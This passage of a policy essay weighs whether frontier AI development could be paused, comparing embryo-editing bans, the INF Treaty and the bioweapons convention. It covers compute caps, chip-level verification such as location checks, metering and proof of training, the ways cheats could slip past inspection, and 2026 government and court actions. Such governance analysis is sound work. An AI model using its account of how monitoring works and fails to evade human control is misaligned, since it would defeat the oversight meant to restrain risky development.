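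Social norms, backed by regulation, did much to restrain drug companies. A company that defied the regulator and infected volunteers would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps its business. Regulators also have a reason to say no, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

AI Impacts expects norms to have some force in AI too, but gives two reasons for pessimism. First, tabooing a research topic may work only while the field is young. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with this in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI already has a large body of research and many people whose careers depend on it. Second, a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, whereas the danger from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the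 number of plants. If so, restraining AI only as well as nuclear power, which many countries still use, would not be enough.

### The ban on editing embryos

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that later generations can inherit. Many laboratories have the necessary skills, so it is a good test of whether a ban can hold when the work isn't confined to a few large facilities that regulators could monitor. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of those, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

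This did not prevent the first attempt. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later revealed a third child. He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan.

Pressure on the ban is growing. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes a Columbia University team that used a more precise method on embryos not meant for pregnancy. The biologist Alexis Komor said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities, and that the team may have broken it. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that aim to edit embryos for pregnancies. One closed in March 2026, but its co-founder has already launched another company. Preventive, also one of the three, has been looking for places that allow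 the work, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetically engineered babies are banned*.

Three gene and cell therapy associations want a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). South Africa withdrew a section on heritable editing from its research guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a wider consultation began in October 2026.

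The ban has been imperfect but useful, since would-be imitators were still preparing eight years after the first births. Companies also give up little by obeying it and waiting for a safer method, because most of the Columbia team's edited embryos had genomes that varied from cell to cell. By contrast, an AI company that stopped would give up its next product while its rivals sold theirs.

### Missiles with inspectors, germs without them

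The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is better evidence about military rivals. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both had considered these weapons key to their security, but by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

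Under the INF Treaty, each side could check that the other complied. NTI's *INF Treaty* lists five types of inspection, including short-notice visits. Yearly quotas allowed 185 of these visits over 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 foreign inspectors lived outside the gates of one former missile plant in each country and checked the vehicles that came out.

The talks took six years, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet Union walked out. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2007, Vladimir Putin suggested reconsidering the treaty because other countries were developing the missiles that the two powers had renounced. By 2011, American officials suspected Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile. The treaty did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so the accusation depended on showing that this one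 was ground-launched. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, while Russia denied the charge and made its own accusations. Even so, the treaty had kept a useful weapon out of both arsenals for about two decades.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The convention has no inspection system. AI Impacts gives this as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. Biological weapons are also easier to disguise than ballistic missiles, because a laboratory that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. Two cases are too few to prove that inspections made the difference, but they suggest that a treaty on AI would need them.

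### How AI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Technology | Profit for those who proceed | Military value | Visibility | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Small for companies, large for some countries | Low | High once it starts | Large countries |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Some, through its links to weapons | High | Governments and power companies |
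| Embryo editing | Small so far | Very low | Low until a birth | Many laboratories |
| INF missiles | None | High | Fairly high with inspectors | Two rival powers, then others |
| Biological weapons | None | High in Soviet eyes | Low | States with advanced biology |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High for data centres, low for the work inside them | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |

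AI is the only technology in the table that scores high on both profit and military value, so the historical successes make a halt look easier than it would be. AI development is also only partly visible. AI Impacts points out that people soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear plant, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. The main advantage is that there are few frontier developers, so an agreement among them would be easier to reach than one among every laboratory that can edit an embryo. This advantage would disappear if training became cheap.

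### What nobody can take back

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than stopping the spread of something that already exists. For example, once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, no government can find and delete every copy. Widespread AI tools are therefore almost impossible to stop. But spreading an existing model doesn't turn it into AGI, and training a much better one still takes enormous numbers of chips.

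How much a pause could achieve depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones, which run only on their owners' computers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

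If the closed developers alone stopped, they would lose their lead in about three months at the current pace, because people could by then download a model as good as any that was on sale when the pause began. A useful pause would therefore have to include the Chinese open-weight developers from the start. If they also stopped, the best downloadable models would stay roughly three months behind the closed ones, though users could still refine them and build better scaffolding.

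The lag is longer when measured from the time leading companies start using their models internally, before release. Groups that use open-weight models also need their own computing power. If OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, as estimated earlier, a group with a thousandth of its capacity could run only 20,000. That would still be enough for a large research laboratory, so open-weight models that could do all AI research would make a pause much harder to maintain.

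### Stopping the largest training runs

Chips are the obvious point of control. Aguirre notes that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and only a few companies design them. A data centre full of these chips is also expensive and hard to move, whereas software can be sent across borders instantly.

In March 2025 he proposed that governments cap the computing that goes into any AI model at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations per second. The cap on total operations would limit how capable a system can become, and the cap on speed would directly restrain a speed explosion. Developers would have to report systems above a hundredth of either limit.

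By his rough conversions, a run at the total cap would occupy about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for nearly four months, which a company would struggle to hide. But the same run would need only about 10,000 of the newer B200 chips, at a cost of roughly $500 million, so each generation of hardware would make cheating easier.

Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If they continued to improve threefold a year, a run at the cap three years from now would match a run with 27 times as much computation today. To keep capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations by then. Halting large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress, since some ideas need testing at full size, but people and AI agents could still run small experiments. Aguirre accepts that a limit on computing might not stay useful for long, and that governments might eventually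 have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

When he proposed his cap, no one had trained a model above it. At the growth rate cited earlier, the world's AI compute has since grown about eightfold. A government that adopted the same cap now might have to withdraw existing models as well as prevent new ones.

### How inspectors would check

An inspector would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Aguirre describes several methods that build on security features like those in modern phones:

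- **Location.** A monitoring station sends a message to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres away.
- **Connections.** Each chip can exchange data only with chips on an approved list, which limits the size of any cluster. Large training runs currently need very fast links among many chips.
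- **Metering.** The chip performs a licensed amount of work and then stops until it receives new permission.
- **Proof of training.** The hardware produces a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing that went into a model.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six overlapping layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheat who defeats one layer may still fail at another. But engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of these devices. Chan and colleagues cite this report and Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) when they urge governments to prepare ways of checking compliance.

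According to Anthropic, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A data center is conspicuous, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Newer training methods make these uses harder to tell apart, because a model that learns from its own attempts at problems spends much of its training doing what it does in ordinary use. To enforce a treaty that banned training but allowed companies to keep selling their models, inspectors would therefore have to examine the computation closely, which neither companies nor armies would want a rival's inspectors to do.

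Another gap is chips that a country has already hidden or makes itself without the security features. Inspectors could compare factory output with the number of chips they can locate, but the missing chips might include broken and lost ones as well as secret ones. Satellites, electricity records and informants would probably be more helpful in detecting a large violation than one using a few thousand chips.

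### What governments and courts did in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

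The withdrawal shows that a government can use existing powers to quickly remove closed models from the market, but not that it can halt AI research. It lasted 19 days, and Anthropic continued to automate more of its research. The same order could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A Reason article argues that the ban would criminalize today's AI. It also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban might attract more votes, but recursive self-improvement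 would be difficult to define. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the law would have to specify how much of the work people must do.

Also in November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. Their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders. If they won, a single court could restrain five major developers without new legislation. But the judge may decide that these laws were never meant for this. Aguirre had recommended a new law that would explicitly allow judges to halt dangerous training.

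None of these measures would bind developers in China. If the bill passed or the plaintiffs won, American companies would have to stop while competitors a few months behind could continue. An American halt could still be a first step towards an international agreement, and it would slow progress if American companies are responsible for much of it.

### A pause that depends on everyone else

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause AI development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

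This is how a participant in a trust dilemma should behave, since restraint is worthwhile if the others can be relied on. But the statement doesn't require Anthropic to give up anything until someone builds the means of verification. The company published it a week after filing paperwork to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of trying to use regulation to slow its rivals, which the company denies.

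Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping its promises. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". This is good evidence that voluntary restraint by one company is fragile, but weaker evidence that an agreement binding its competitors too would be.

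Anthropic could make the offer more credible by accepting inspection before anyone else does. METR's eleven weeks inside the company are a partial precedent, but the published report was heavily redacted, which suggests how hard it would be to satisfy inspectors from a rival company or country. Anthropic warns that verification systems such as the INF Treaty's took decades to build. Negotiating the treaty took only six years, but the negotiations built on earlier arms control, and six years is a long time at the current pace of AI.

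### The power to slow research, and its price

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of slowing automated AI research before they need them, but don't call for an immediate halt. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how quickly that research is progressing. Independent auditors might test new systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

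Governments could then set conditions for continuing, such as reliable monitoring or a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Data-centre operators could develop ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. Reporting is the most feasible of these steps because governments already require some of it, though current rules do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally. A limit on capability increases would be harder to enforce, because a company near the limit would dispute any measurement as uncertain as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

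Aguirre would also use financial pressure. Developers of AGI, as he defines it, would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of tools could qualify for milder rules. This wouldn't require a treaty, and it would give companies a reason to stop short of AGI. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and Aguirre thinks the largest risks need licensing, with proof of safety before development begins.

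A government could abuse any of these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let it slow every company except a favoured one. Secrecy makes such abuse hard to detect, and The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI. Controls built into chips would be even more powerful, since whoever issued the permissions could switch off much of an economy's computing. Aguirre suggests dividing that authority. For example, if chips needed permission from any three of five governments, no government could license them or shut them down alone.

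A pause could also delay medical cures and other benefits, which Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. As an example of the harm caution can do, AI Impacts estimates that the lack of challenge trials for covid vaccines led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Such harm is a reason to limit the length of a pause, but not necessarily to reject one, especially if uncontrolled AI could kill far more people. A fixed term, like the ten years proposed for embryo editing, would limit the harm, but every competitor would know the end date and could have its chips ready by then.
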